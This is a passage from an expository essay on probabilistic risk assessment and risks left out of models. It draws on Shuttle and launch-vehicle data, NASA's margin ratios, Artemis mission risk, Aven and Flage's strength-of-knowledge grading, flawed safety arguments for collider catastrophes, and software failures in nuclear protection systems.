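To estimate what a thorough PRA would have found in 1981, before either accident, Benjamin and colleagues replaced the probabilities of a booster failure and a debris strike with the much lower values that applied late in the program. The estimate for the first flight fell to 1 in 42, so the hindsight risk was about 3.5 times the risk that analysts could have known about. The ratio was about 5 just before the 25th flight, Challenger's last, and about 3 before the 87th.

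Nobody performed the careful PRA that these factors describe, and the estimates people did make varied much more. In 1982 a contractor used engineering judgment to put the risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, which is 80 to 800 times lower than the hindsight figure for the first flight. A year later another contractor relied more on data and estimated 1 in 35, which is three times too low. NASA's own first PRA, in 1995, covered part of the Shuttle and gave 1 in 131.

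The hindsight risk also rose at times. Late in the program, a federal directive led NASA to stop using Freon to apply the tank's foam. Far more debris then struck the orbiter, and the risk of losing the crew rose by about 80 percent. The Shuttle had flown more than 80 times by then, so a change of material can add new UU risk even to a mature system.

The hindsight figures may be too high. The curve that Benjamin and colleagues fitted to them implies about six lost crews in the first 120 flights. The Shuttle lost two. If the curve were right, there would be only about a one in twenty chance of two or fewer losses. If the error lies in the booster and debris estimates, the factor of 5 is also too high.

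### The first five launches

Uncrewed rockets have failed often enough to give better statistics. Benjamin and colleagues tabulated launches from 1957 to 1999 for 19 families of launch vehicle. Among the 15 families that flew at least five times, 28 percent of the first five launches failed (21 of 75). The failure rate over all 3,665 launches in the table was 6.8 percent, about a quarter of the early rate.

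The problem continued after the early Cold War. The nine families introduced by 1970 failed in 13 of their 45 early launches (29%), and the six introduced from 1975 onward failed in 8 of 30 (27%).

Benjamin and colleagues also fitted curves to the failure histories of the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets (which they treat as one family), the American Atlas and Delta rockets, and the Shuttle. In each case the total risk halved after about 40 flights. They attribute the similar rates to the programs' shared policy of fixing each cause of failure as soon as it appeared.

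A rocket can fail often in its early flights for reasons its engineers expected, so a high early failure rate doesn't prove that a risk model was incomplete. To find the UU risk, Benjamin and colleagues needed the risk that a PRA would have calculated at the time. Nobody had performed PRAs for the early rockets, so they inferred it from the failure curves, in effect treating the steep early fall as UU risk and the slower decline afterward as known risk. By this estimate, the initial total risk was about ten times the known risk for Molniya and Soyuz, three times for Atlas, and no more than the known risk for Delta, whose engineers had already replaced the unreliable parts of an earlier rocket called Thor.

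Delta casts doubt on this method because its risk fell at the same rate as that of the others, even though by the method's estimate it had almost no UU risk to remove. A steep early fall can therefore have another cause, such as ordinary improvements to parts known to be weak.

### From a ratio to a margin

NASA's safety threshold for a new crewed system is the highest tolerable chance of losing the crew when the system first flies. NASA also sets a stricter goal for the long term. In *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety*, Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues (2014) write that both refer to actual risk, including risk from unknown or underappreciated (UU) scenarios. They would therefore subtract a margin for UU risk from the threshold and require the total from the probabilistic risk assessment to stay below what remains.

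Benjamin and colleagues express the margin as a multiple of the known risk. If *r* is this margin ratio, then

total risk = known risk × (1 + r).

Suppose a PRA for a new capsule gives a 1 in 300 chance of losing the crew, and the margin ratio is 4. The margin is then 4/300, which brings the total to 5/300, or 1 in 60. The table shows the suggested ratios, and its last column gives the total for this capsule. "New technology" here includes new combinations of old technology, designs scaled up or down beyond what engineers understand, and tightly coupled parts.

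| Margin ratio | Conditions | Past example | 1 in 300 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with signs that the risk has leveled off | Shuttle, Atlas, Delta, Molniya/Soyuz after 125 flights | 1 in 300 |
| About 1 | At most mild time pressure; safety ahead of cost and schedule; inclusive management; no significantly new technology | Delta, first 75 flights | 1 in 150 |
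| About 2 | At least moderate time pressure; cost and schedule at least equal to safety; fairly hierarchical management; new technology | Atlas, first 75 flights | 1 in 100 |
| About 2 | Significant time pressure and new technology, but safety first and inclusive management | Shuttle, if the improvements made after Columbia had been in place | 1 in 100 |
| About 4 | Significant time pressure; cost or schedule at least equal to safety; fairly hierarchical management; new technology | Shuttle, first 75 flights | 1 in 60 |
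| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure; cost or schedule well ahead of safety; highly hierarchical management; technology well beyond existing knowledge | Molniya/Soyuz, first 75 flights | 1 in 30 |

Benjamin and colleagues call 4 typical for complex systems with little or no operating experience. In a shorter version of the paper (2014), they had said that UU risk is commonly four or five times the known risk.

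The ratios are meant for a full-scope PRA whose results are in line with those for similar systems with long records. They don't cover scenarios that analysts knowingly left out. For instance, an analyst who left out fires couldn't account for them by multiplying the result by five.

Using a ratio is also accurate only if known and UU risk fall together. Sometimes they do. After the Columbia accident, NASA began photographing the Shuttle's surface in orbit to look for foam damage, which also helped protect crews against damage from micrometeoroids and orbital debris. But suppose a program starts with a calculated risk of 1 in 150 and a ratio of 4, then halves the calculated risk by strengthening one valve. The formula now gives a total risk of 1 in 60. Strengthening the valve didn't change the UU risk, which is still 4/150, so the total is really 1/300 + 4/150, or about 1 in 33. Benjamin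 and colleagues acknowledge that narrow fixes don't reduce UU risk, and after such a fix an analyst should keep the old margin instead of recalculating it.

Dezfuli and colleagues have the organization that sets the safety requirement choose the ratio, while the builder only has to show that the calculated risk meets the requirement. This is sensible because a builder would have an obvious reason to describe its schedule as relaxed and its managers as inclusive. The margin shrinks as flights reveal failures and engineers remove their causes.

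### A Bayesian version

Everett and Dezfuli make the unknown part an explicit entry in the fault tree, beside the known causes. Let K be the probability of failure from known causes, U the probability from unknown causes, and T the total. If the two sets of causes are independent, the system survives only if it survives both:

1 − T = (1 − K)(1 − U).

Solving for U gives

U = (T − K) / (1 − K).

In their illustration, K has a mean of 0.1 and T a mean of 0.3. Putting the means into the formula gives U = 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. Using whole probability distributions instead, they obtained a mean of 0.23. In these symbols, the completeness factor is

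C = K / T,

which is 0.1/0.3, or one third. It carries the same information as the margin ratio, since C = 1/(1 + r). A ratio of 4 means that the PRA has captured a fifth of the risk.

The value of T in the formula has to come from outside the PRA, and Everett and Dezfuli take it from what experts believe about systems of the same type. They note that failure rates for launch vehicles have historically fallen no lower than about 1 in 200 per launch, so a new design is unlikely to do better than, say, 1 in 500. If a PRA for a new rocket gave 1 in 2,000, an analyst who accepted the 1 in 500 figure would conclude that the PRA had probably captured at most a quarter of the risk.

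The PRA result should also change what the experts believe about T. Everett and Dezfuli treat K as evidence about T, using a distribution for the completeness factor, C = K/T, with a mean of 0.3. Suppose, for simplicity, that experts think T is either 0.2 or 0.4, with equal probability, and the PRA then gives K = 0.1. C must be 0.5 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. Under Everett and Dezfuli's distribution, values near 0.25 are about six times as likely as values near 0.5. Doubling T also spreads the distribution over twice the range of K, which halves this ratio to about three to one. The experts should therefore give 0.4 a probability of about 75 percent.

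That answer depends heavily on the distribution for C. If the experts had thought values near 0.5 and 0.25 equally likely, the same PRA result would have shifted their estimate the other way, to a 67 percent probability for 0.2. The evidence for both C and T comes from past systems, so an analyst can easily count the same history twice. Everett and Dezfuli also treat the PRA's distribution for K as 100 independent samples, although all 100 come from one analysis, and this makes K look almost exactly known.

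They assume that the known and unknown causes are independent, but in the illustration they also assume that the uncertainties about K and U are perfectly correlated. These assumptions are compatible. A badly run program may have a high K and a high U, so learning that one is high raises the estimate of the other, even if a known failure on any given flight doesn't make an unknown one more likely. They assume perfect correlation partly because it makes the calculation much simpler.

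The method has the advantage of counting successful flights as evidence. If a system with Everett and Dezfuli's distribution for U flew ten times without a failure from an unknown cause, the mean of U would fall from 0.23 to about 0.18, while the same flights would hardly change an ordinary PRA.

### How far to trust the ratios

The table of margin ratios includes conditions on time pressure, priorities, management style and technology, but it is based on four launch systems, too few to show how much each condition matters. The rows for Atlas and the early Shuttle differ mainly in whether the time pressure was "moderate" or "significant," so the choice of adjective can double the margin. Benjamin and colleagues also already knew how often each system had failed when they chose these descriptions.

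The table gives Delta a margin ratio of about 1, but the accompanying analysis implies a ratio of roughly 0, because Delta's initial total risk was about equal to its known risk. The higher figure may be deliberate caution. Delta's row describes the most favorable conditions a new system can meet, so the table has no new system with a ratio near 0, although Delta apparently was one.

The initial failure rates also depend on how they are calculated. For Atlas, Benjamin and colleagues divided the first ten failures by the 19 flights it took to reach them, which gave a rate of 0.53. They report that other analysts got significantly higher and lower initial rates from the same data by using other methods.

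The argument for these allowances also draws on nuclear power. By the end of 2012, the world's reactors had experienced three core melt accidents (counting Fukushima as one) in 15,080 reactor-years, or about one per 5,000 reactor-years. The Reactor Safety Study had predicted one per 20,000, so the observed rate was about four times as high. But with only three accidents, the 95 percent interval for that factor runs from about 0.8 to 12. The study was also about American reactors, while the count includes Chernobyl, a Soviet reactor of a very different design.

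Hindsight tends to make the ratios too high. After an accident, investigators raise the probability of whatever happened, which is right if they have found a real weakness but overstates the risk if the accident was bad luck. Benjamin and colleagues admit that a single accident like Fukushima can't distinguish an underappreciated risk from a very rare event. Hindsight can also make the ratios too low, because the hindsight model could be missing a scenario that was dangerous throughout the Shuttle program but never caused an accident.

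The ratio of 0 for mature systems is also optimistic. Even 125 flights without a loss would show with 95 percent confidence only that the risk per flight is below about 1 in 42, which isn't enough to confirm a calculated risk of 1 in 300.

The method's most serious limit is that every version needs a class of comparable systems. A new rocket reaches orbit in much the same way as thousands before it, so its designers can learn something from the average of earlier rockets. A lander that refuels in orbit before going to the Moon has no such class, and a general-purpose AI system may not have one either.

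### A rough allowance or an implicit zero

These weaknesses give good reason to doubt that the right ratio is 4, but little reason to use 0. A decision maker who compares a PRA total directly with a safety threshold is using 0, which Benjamin and colleagues point out amounts to assuming that UU risks are small. For new systems, that assumption has less evidence behind it than any other ratio in the table, and Delta is the case that best supports it.

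The choice of allowance matters most when comparing a new system with an old one. Suppose NASA can launch a crew on an old rocket that has lost about 1 flight in 100 over a long record, or on a new one with a calculated risk of 1 in 300. With no allowance, the new rocket looks three times as safe. If the ratio of unmodeled to calculated risk is 4, the new rocket's total risk is 1 in 60, and the old rocket is safer. The two are equally safe at a ratio of 2, so NASA only needs to judge whether the ratio is likely to be above or below 2.

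An allowance is less useful for choosing between two new designs from the same team, since both would get about the same ratio. Engineers also can't use it to find out what to fix. If analysts have already chosen pessimistic inputs because they worry about unknown failures, adding an allowance counts those failures twice. They can avoid this by using realistic inputs and stating the allowance separately.

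NASA already requires such reserves for cost, schedule and mass. Benjamin and colleagues note that the Shuttle program cost 4.6 times its original estimate after adjusting for inflation, and the James Webb Space Telescope 3.6 times. Cost overruns are a poor guide to the right safety margin, but they share some causes with underestimated risks, such as optimism and unfamiliar technology.

### Artemis

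The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts, has asked for a margin for unknown failure modes. Its 2014 annual report warned that the actual risk of NASA's Space Launch System rocket and Orion capsule could be "significantly higher" than the calculated risk, especially on early flights.

The Space Launch System and Orion first carried a crew on Artemis II, a flight around the Moon. *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?* (Wall, 2026) reports that at a briefing in March 2026, NASA officials refused to give a figure for the risk. John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, said that new rockets succeed on their first flight about half the time, and that a program flying regularly might expect about 1 failure in 50 by its second or third flight. Artemis II would come more than three years after the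 first flight, so he placed its risk between those two rates. His failure rate for first flights is higher than in the record that Benjamin and colleagues compiled, in which 5 of 19 first launches failed, though their data stop in 1999.

Honeycutt said that NASA had worked on estimates of the chance of losing the crew, but "I'm not sure we understand what they mean." He explained that the models ranked micrometeoroids and orbital debris as the biggest danger, while the last two disasters had arisen during launch. His doubt is reasonable because earlier models had badly underestimated the risks from the Shuttle's boosters and foam, though two accidents can't prove the ranking wrong. That doubt is a reason to publish a wide range and the assumptions behind it. NASA gave no figure, so the public could not compare the risk with those of other missions.

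Orion also had a known problem with its heat shield, which had come back from the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022 with unexpected damage. NASA kept a nearly identical shield for Artemis II and changed the flight path. Wattles (2026), in *Artemis II's return to Earth will test Orion's biggest flaw*, reported that former astronauts disagreed about this plan. Danny Olivas, who had served on a team reviewing the damage, believed that NASA understood the problem, while Charlie Camarda, a heat shield expert, called the plan "crazy." NASA replied that changing how it made the shield would introduce new uncertainties. The test flight had revealed a previously unknown problem, but people who had studied the damage still disagreed about how dangerous it was.

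Artemis II launched on April 1, 2026, and brought its crew home. In *Cabin leak suspected*, Dobrijevic (2026) reports that crew member Victor Glover later described a warning of a suspected cabin leak that came 15 minutes before a crucial engine burn. The safe return is weak evidence about the risk to the crew, because a crew would return safely 99.7 percent of the time if the risk were 1 in 300, 98.3 percent if it were 1 in 60, and 90 percent if it were 1 in 10.

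NASA's inspector general reported in March 2026 that the loss-of-crew threshold for the first two planned landings was about 1 in 40 for operations at the Moon and 1 in 30 for the whole trip from launch to splashdown (Spaceflight Now, *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk*, 2026). Operations at the Moon therefore account for three quarters of the allowed risk. A threshold is the most risk NASA will accept, so the actual risk could be higher or lower, although Wall describes these numbers as estimates. He also quotes the inspector general's figure of 1 in 10 for Apollo. Shuttle managers believed they were operating at 1 in 100, but NASA later put the risk of the early flights at 1 in 10.

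The landing plans include much of what Benjamin and colleagues associate with large UU risk. In February 2026 the safety panel rated Artemis III, then the first planned landing, as high risk because of its "stacking of firsts." *NASA Safety Panel Warns of “High Risk” for Artemis III* (2026) lists among these firsts the first use of SpaceX's lander, its refueling in space, new spacesuits, and the first landing at the lunar south pole. The panel also wanted to ensure that schedule pressure didn't override efforts to reduce risk. But its chair praised NASA's risk management in NASA's announcement of the report, so the management conditions for a ratio of 4 may not apply. By October the panel was preparing to recommend that NASA re-examine its plans for a landing on Artemis IV, according to *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026).

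If the risk from unknown failure modes in a landing is 2 to 4 times the calculated risk, the calculated risk has to be between 1 in 90 and 1 in 150 to keep the actual risk at 1 in 30. If NASA instead compared the calculated risk directly with the 1 in 30 threshold, a mission that just passed would have an actual risk between 1 in 10 and 1 in 6.

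## Strength of knowledge and the limits of probability alone

The spacecraft analysts tried to correct a risk total by adding a number for what it left out. Terje Aven and Roger Flage, risk researchers at the University of Stavanger in Norway, want analysts to report the number alongside a judgment of how good the knowledge behind it is.

*Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty* (Flage, Aven and colleagues, 2014) treats the probabilities in a risk assessment as degrees of belief. An analyst who gives a gas leak a probability of 5 percent is as unsure about the leak as about drawing a red ball from an urn with 5 red balls in 100. That belief depends on what the analyst knows, so the probability of an event A is P(A|K), where K stands for the data, models and assumptions behind it. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017)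 gives the example of an offshore installation that has had many small leaks but no large one. Similar installations have had large leaks about twice in 100 years of operation, and the analyst settles on a probability of 5 in 100 for next year. Someone who compared the installation with different ones would get a different number.

Two probabilities can then be equal although the knowledge behind them is very unequal:

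P(A|K₁) = P(B|K₂).

The association's example is a probability of 50 percent, which could describe a coin toss or a possible terrorist attack. Someone who sees only the number can't tell what kind of knowledge it is based on. This matters because the decision maker is usually not the analyst. A politician choosing flood defenses, for example, gets the probability but has to trust the background knowledge, K, behind it.

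Aven and Flage conclude that a description of risk needs the possible consequences, a measure of uncertainty (usually a probability) and an account of the knowledge behind both. Because that knowledge can be wrong, they also want analysts to search for events that would be surprising given that knowledge. Norway's petroleum safety regulator, the PSA, has adopted a similar view. It defines risk as the consequences of an activity "with associated uncertainty," to keep companies from making important decisions on too weak a basis.

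Almost everyone agrees that probabilities depend on background knowledge (K), but they disagree about whether K needs to be stated separately or whether a good enough probability already includes it.

### Two valves at 1 in 10,000

Flage and Aven grade knowledge on four criteria. Knowledge is weak if any of the weak conditions in the table below holds, strong only if all the strong conditions hold, and medium otherwise.

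A hypothetical gas platform operator is choosing between two emergency valves. The old valve has failed 30 times in 300,000 uses, or 1 in 10,000. The new valve is untested. It has two seals and fails only if both seals fail. Its designers guess that each seal fails once in 100 uses and assume that the two fail independently, which also gives 1 in 10,000.

| Criterion | Weak | Strong | Old valve | New valve |
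|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Strong simplifications | Very reasonable | Strong: future use will resemble past use | Weak: nobody has checked that the seals fail independently |
| Data | Missing or unreliable | Plentiful and reliable | Strong: 300,000 uses | Weak: no tests |
| Experts | Disagree | Broadly agree | Strong | Weak: they disagree about how the seals behave in the cold |
| Understanding of the phenomena | Poor, with no models or bad ones | Good, with models that predict accurately enough | Strong | Medium: familiar parts in a new arrangement |

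Suppose the platform's limit is 1 failure in 5,000 uses. The estimated failure rates of both valves are within that limit. If the old valve's true failure rate were at the limit, we would expect about 60 failures by now, and the chance of seeing 30 or fewer would be well under 1 in 10,000. For the new valve, suppose a tenth of each seal's failures come from a cause, such as cold, that also disables the other seal. The valve then fails about 1 time in 900, far over the limit.

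A manager who sees only "1 in 10,000" for each valve would buy the cheaper one. If she also sees the grades, she might keep the old valve for now and pay for cold-weather tests of the new one. The new valve's weak grade doesn't mean that it is worse. The designers may have been too pessimistic about the seals, and the tests could show that the new valve is safer.

One weakness of the grades is that experts can agree and still be wrong. After two dozen Shuttle flights, many engineers would have graded their knowledge of the boosters fairly high. Later versions of the scheme add a condition that might have helped, described in the web article *Assessing the Strength of Knowledge* as whether anyone has checked the knowledge for things that other people know and the analysts don't. Grades are also harder to use in a summary of many risks, and Taarup (2025), in *The Use of Expert Knowledge in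 the Danish National Risk Profile*, calls for more debate about how well they work in such reports.

### Checking what happens if an assumption fails

A grade of "weak" doesn't identify which assumption to worry about, but Aven's assumption-deviation analysis is a method for doing so. *Incorporating assumption deviation risk in quantitative risk assessments* (Khorsandi and Aven, 2017) built it into ordinary quantitative assessments. For each assumption, analysts judge how far reality might depart from it, how likely that is, how it would affect the result, and how much knowledge supports these judgments. By contrast, an ordinary sensitivity analysis only recalculates the result with a different input.

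Flage and colleagues give the example of a process plant whose risk analysis assumes that leaking gas ignites at once. The analysis reports the expected value E[X | T = 0], where X is the number of deaths and T is the time to ignition in seconds. The analysts would then consider a delayed ignition, for example E[X | T = 30], and ask how likely such a delay is. An assumption is critical if the knowledge behind it is weak and departures from it would raise the risk significantly.

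A larger trial used a model of river flooding at a nuclear plant, built by the French utility EDF. Bani-Mustafa, Flage and colleagues, in *An extended method for evaluating assumptions deviations in quantitative risk assessment*, examined ten of its assumptions. One was that analysts can fit a curve to observed river flows and extend it to flows that have never occurred, as the hydrologist did in the screening example. EDF's experts thought there was a 50 percent chance that this was wrong, and that the affected probability might be 50 percent too low. An error of 24 percent would have been enough to push the plant's flood risk over the limit, so the assumption came out as "very critical." (The limit was artificial, chosen to illustrate the method, so the result says little about the real plant.)

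The scoring can also produce nonsense. Another assumption rated "very critical" was that a flood is certain (probability 1) to bring debris that clogs the cooling system. The experts judged that the true probability might be 90 percent higher, but a probability can't exceed 1, so the assumption can only overstate the risk. Because the scores depend on such judgments, analysts should check that the judgments make sense before ranking assumptions by score.

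A more serious limit is that Bani-Mustafa and colleagues consider only assumptions that change a number in the model. They leave out assumptions about its structure, such as the assumption that it includes every scenario that matters. Analysts may not have written that assumption down. *Assumptions in quantitative risk assessments* points out that a probability judgment can contain tacit assumptions, such as a belief about how a system works, even when nobody has formulated any.

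### Three kinds of black swan

The search for surprises is meant to cover this gap. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, defines a black swan as an extreme event that is surprising relative to somebody's knowledge or beliefs. He distinguishes three kinds:

- Unknown unknowns, which nobody knew about.
- Unknown knowns, which the analysts didn't know about but other people did.
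- Events that the analysts knew about but judged so improbable that they didn't believe they would happen.

The stuck valve at Three Mile Island was an unknown known for the operators, because the engineer's warning had not reached them, and the Shuttle's foam strikes were of the third kind. Clear unknown unknowns seem rare in the history of reactors and spacecraft, but they may look rarer in hindsight than they were, because investigators can usually find somebody who had noticed something before the accident.

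The categories are useful because each calls for different work. Analysts can find unknown knowns by asking people outside the team, and they can recheck their reasons for dismissing hazards. Neither step helps much with unknown unknowns. In *On “Black Swans” and “Perfect Storms”*, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell (2012), a risk analyst at Stanford University, criticizes the popular use of these images, writing that industry and government have used them as excuses to wait for an accident before acting. Aven's categories partly address her concern, because in two of the three, somebody already had the relevant knowledge.

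### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians, who express all uncertainty about facts as probability, think that Aven and Flage's criticism applies to careless probabilities rather than to probability itself. Flage and colleagues quote George Apostolakis, a nuclear risk analyst and former NRC commissioner, who holds that there is only one kind of uncertainty, lack of knowledge, and that probability always measures degree of belief. Paté-Cornell likewise argues that a rational decision maker combines randomness and lack of knowledge into a single probability. On this view, analysts should represent weak knowledge with a wider distribution.

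A coin toss and a terrorist attack can both be assigned a probability of 50 percent, but with different degrees of confidence. The statistician Dennis Lindley suggested writing such probabilities as, say, 1/2 and 100/200, with larger numbers indicating greater confidence. The two fractions are equal, but they respond differently to evidence. Suppose a process produces ten successes in a row. If the starting point was one success and one failure, as for an unfamiliar process, the probability of another success rises to 11/12, or 92 percent. If it was 100 successes and 100 failures, as for an ordinary coin, the probability rises only to 110/210, or 52 percent.

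The new valve looks different in this light too. Its "1 in 10,000" was the probability *if* the seals fail independently. Suppose the engineers think there is one chance in five that the seals share a cause of failure, as described above. The probability of failure is then

0.8 × 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.00108 ≈ 0.0003,

or about 1 in 3,400, which is over the platform's limit. The two valves never had the same probability. The designers had left their doubts out of the number, and putting them back gives the manager her warning without a separate grade.

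This doesn't settle every case, because two honest probabilities can still be equal. Suppose a third valve has a 90 percent chance of being practically perfect and a 10 percent chance of a defect that makes it fail once in 1,000 uses. On average it fails once in 10,000 uses, like the old valve, so the two are equally risky for a single use. Over 1,000 uses, however, the old valve has about a 0.5 percent chance of failing at least twice, and the third valve about 2.6 percent. The third valve is also worth testing, since 1,000 tests would have about a 63 percent chance of revealing the defect if it exists. All of this follows from the distribution, and a grade of "medium" would convey little of it.

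The Bayesians' strongest objection is that a separate grade for strength of knowledge comes with no rule for combining it with the probability. Suppose one design has a risk of 1 in 5,000 with strong knowledge behind it, and another has a risk of 1 in 10,000 with weak knowledge. If a manager multiplies the second risk by three to account for the weak knowledge, she has adjusted the probability, as Bayesians recommend. If she won't name a factor, another manager with the same report can reach the opposite decision, and neither can show that the other made a mistake.

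Aven replies that this picture assumes the analyst and the decision maker are the same person. Flage and colleagues accept that someone assessing a risk for her own decision can reasonably put everything into a probability. But an adviser can't do this for a minister, a company and the people living next to the plant, who may not share the adviser's beliefs. Flage and colleagues add that no analyst can average over everything, because some data and some understanding of the phenomena always remain in K, and the wide distribution depends on these as much as the narrow one did.

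They also acknowledge that an analyst who feels that "0.3" is arbitrary can report an interval such as 0.2 to 0.5, but then has two arbitrary numbers. Until someone solves this problem, they advise analysts with poor knowledge to keep exact probabilities and describe that knowledge alongside them.

The separation between analyst and decision maker is a good reason to report the knowledge behind a probability, and few Bayesians would object. A minister who wants to form her own probability needs to know how far to trust the analyst's. The four criteria are a sensible checklist for that, but the separation doesn't provide the missing rule.

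In practice the two sides agree about many cases. When an assumption has known alternatives and experts can defend the weights they assign to them, as with the seals, averaging is better, and Flage and colleagues themselves recommend it as a way to remove critical assumptions. The two sides disagree when the weights would be largely invented, as they would be for scenarios missing from the list. A Bayesian will still give a number, perhaps using one of the numerical allowances proposed for spacecraft, while Aven would rather describe the ignorance than quantify it. If someone has to compare a total with a numerical limit, the Bayesian is right, because the comparison treats anything left out as zero. For deciding what to investigate next, a grade and a list of critical assumptions may be enough, and they avoid presenting a guess as a calculated result.

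### The chance that the argument is wrong

The disagreement is sharpest for very small probabilities. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what to believe when a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's figure holds only if its argument is sound, and among a billion arguments that look watertight there are surely many with a hidden flaw. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

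P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|¬A) P(¬A),

where ¬A means that the argument is flawed. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if there is one. The flaw contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, and the total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻⁶ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶.

That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. Doubt about an argument could lower an estimate of 50 percent as easily as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. The correction matters little when the calculated risk is high, where it could turn 10 percent into 10.001 percent.

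Retractions and medication errors provide some evidence of how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious flaws is probably higher. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though patients' lives depend on correct calculations.

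A flaw can be in the calculation, the model or the underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another was written for metric ones. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test neglected a reaction involving lithium-7 in their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody then knew about radioactive heating.

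Some published probabilities are so small that they are almost uninformative. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, would create a disastrous black hole. Even a one in a billion chance of a mistake in the argument is 10³¹ times larger than 10⁻⁴⁰.

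P(X|¬A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, is the hardest number to estimate. The result is almost proportional to it, so someone who wants an alarming or reassuring answer can get one by choosing its value. With the same 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, raising P(X|¬A) from one in a million to one in ten raises the total probability of catastrophe from two in a billion to one in 10,000.

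When a safety argument turns out to be flawed, a reasonable starting point is what one would have believed without it. The flaw removes a reason for confidence but doesn't usually provide a reason to expect disaster. If physicists would have thought a collider catastrophe very unlikely before anyone wrote a safety report, they should mostly return to that belief if the report's argument fails. The exception is a flaw that is itself evidence of danger, as the neglected lithium reaction was.

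Past flaws can also be informative. In 1999 physicists put the risk that an earlier American collider would produce a dangerous form of matter below 2×10⁻⁹ per year of operation. Their argument took about 30 steps, so an error rate of only 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3 percent chance of a flaw. The argument was in fact flawed because it relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions for billions of years. Observers can only find themselves on a planet that survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected this in 2005, after the collider had run for five years, and their new bound was lower, at 10⁻¹² per year. Ord and colleagues present the case as a warning about flawed arguments, but it also shows that a flawed argument's conclusion can hold up. One case is too few to estimate how often this happens, and there is no longer record for machines that might destroy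 the Earth.

Independent arguments reduce the dependence on this number. If a second safety argument has a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, for reasons unrelated to the first, both fail with probability 10⁻⁵, and the contribution from flaws falls from one in a million to one in 100 million. But if both rely on a theory that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the contribution can't fall below one in 10 million, however many more arguments rely on that theory. Mangano and a colleague built the main black-hole analysis in layers of this kind. They argued that black holes would decay, that any that didn't decay would keep an electric charge and so be detectable in nature, and that stars would already have shown the effects of any that remained dangerous.

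One can also work backward from an acceptable level of risk. Ord and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider. With 6.5 billion people at risk, flaws in the safety argument must then contribute less than 1.5×10⁻⁷ to the probability of catastrophe. If the argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw has to be below 0.15 percent. They call it overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument. A physicist could reply that the chance is below 0.15 percent because the disaster would require several unsupported hypotheses to be true together. That reply may well be right, but it is another argument about physics that could also be flawed.

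## Software in nuclear risk models

Software, like a safety argument, can contain a flaw that nobody has noticed. Nuclear plants increasingly use software for instrumentation and control, the equipment that measures plant conditions and operates machinery. The most important of this equipment for safety is the reactor protection system, which detects dangerous conditions, shuts down the reactor and starts the emergency pumps. Older protection systems used relays and analog electronics, and analysts could take their failure rates from long operating records. Analysts have argued since the 1990s about how to include the digital replacements in a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), and some have left the software out.

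### How a program fails

Software doesn't wear out as pumps do. A program that gives a wrong answer today would have given the same answer on its first day from the same inputs and internal state. The fault was present from the start but had no effect until the plant produced inputs that triggered it. The National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) uses the term "error crystals" for the regions of possible inputs in which a program goes wrong. A failure occurs when a changing series of readings enters one of these regions.

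Adding identical channels doesn't protect against a software fault they all share. Suppose a protection system has four identical channels and works if any two of them do. The hardware in each channel fails on one demand in 1,000, independently of the others. The system fails only if at least three channels fail, which has a probability of about 4 × 0.001³, or 4×10⁻⁹. Now suppose the program fails on one demand in 10,000. All four channels run the same program on nearly the same readings, so they fail together, and the system's failure probability is 1×10⁻⁴. That is 25,000 times higher, and a fifth channel running the same program wouldn't reduce it.

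Redundant channels in real designs can share weaknesses because most use similar digital platforms or software, as Zhang, Bao and colleagues note in *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems*. The National Research Council cites a survey of fault-tolerant digital control systems that had 279 failures of a single channel and 55 of several channels at once in 90 system-years. Redundancy therefore failed to contain about one failure in six. The surveyors attributed nine of the 55 to software.

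Software failures are also hard to list. A valve can stick open, stick closed or leak, but a program can crash, freeze, respond late or give a wrong answer, which covers every output except the right one. To make the list manageable, analysts use failure-mode taxonomies to turn a description of the digital system into a standard set of failure modes for a fault tree. Liu, Ma and Lane (2026), in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, reviewed several taxonomies and found recurring categories but no agreed scheme. A taxonomy helps different analysts record the same event in the same way, but it gives less assurance of completeness, because "incorrect output" is as broad an entry as "fire" would have been in 1974.

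### Does a program have a failure probability?

Some software engineers told the National Research Council's committee that software can't fail, because nothing in it physically changes when it produces a wrong result. Others held that a program either works or doesn't, so its reliability is one or zero. The usual reply is that the inputs are random even if the program isn't. If one demand in 10,000 falls in a region of inputs that the program handles incorrectly, the program fails on one demand in 10,000 on average. This probability depends on both the program and how it is used, so the same program could have a different failure probability at another plant.

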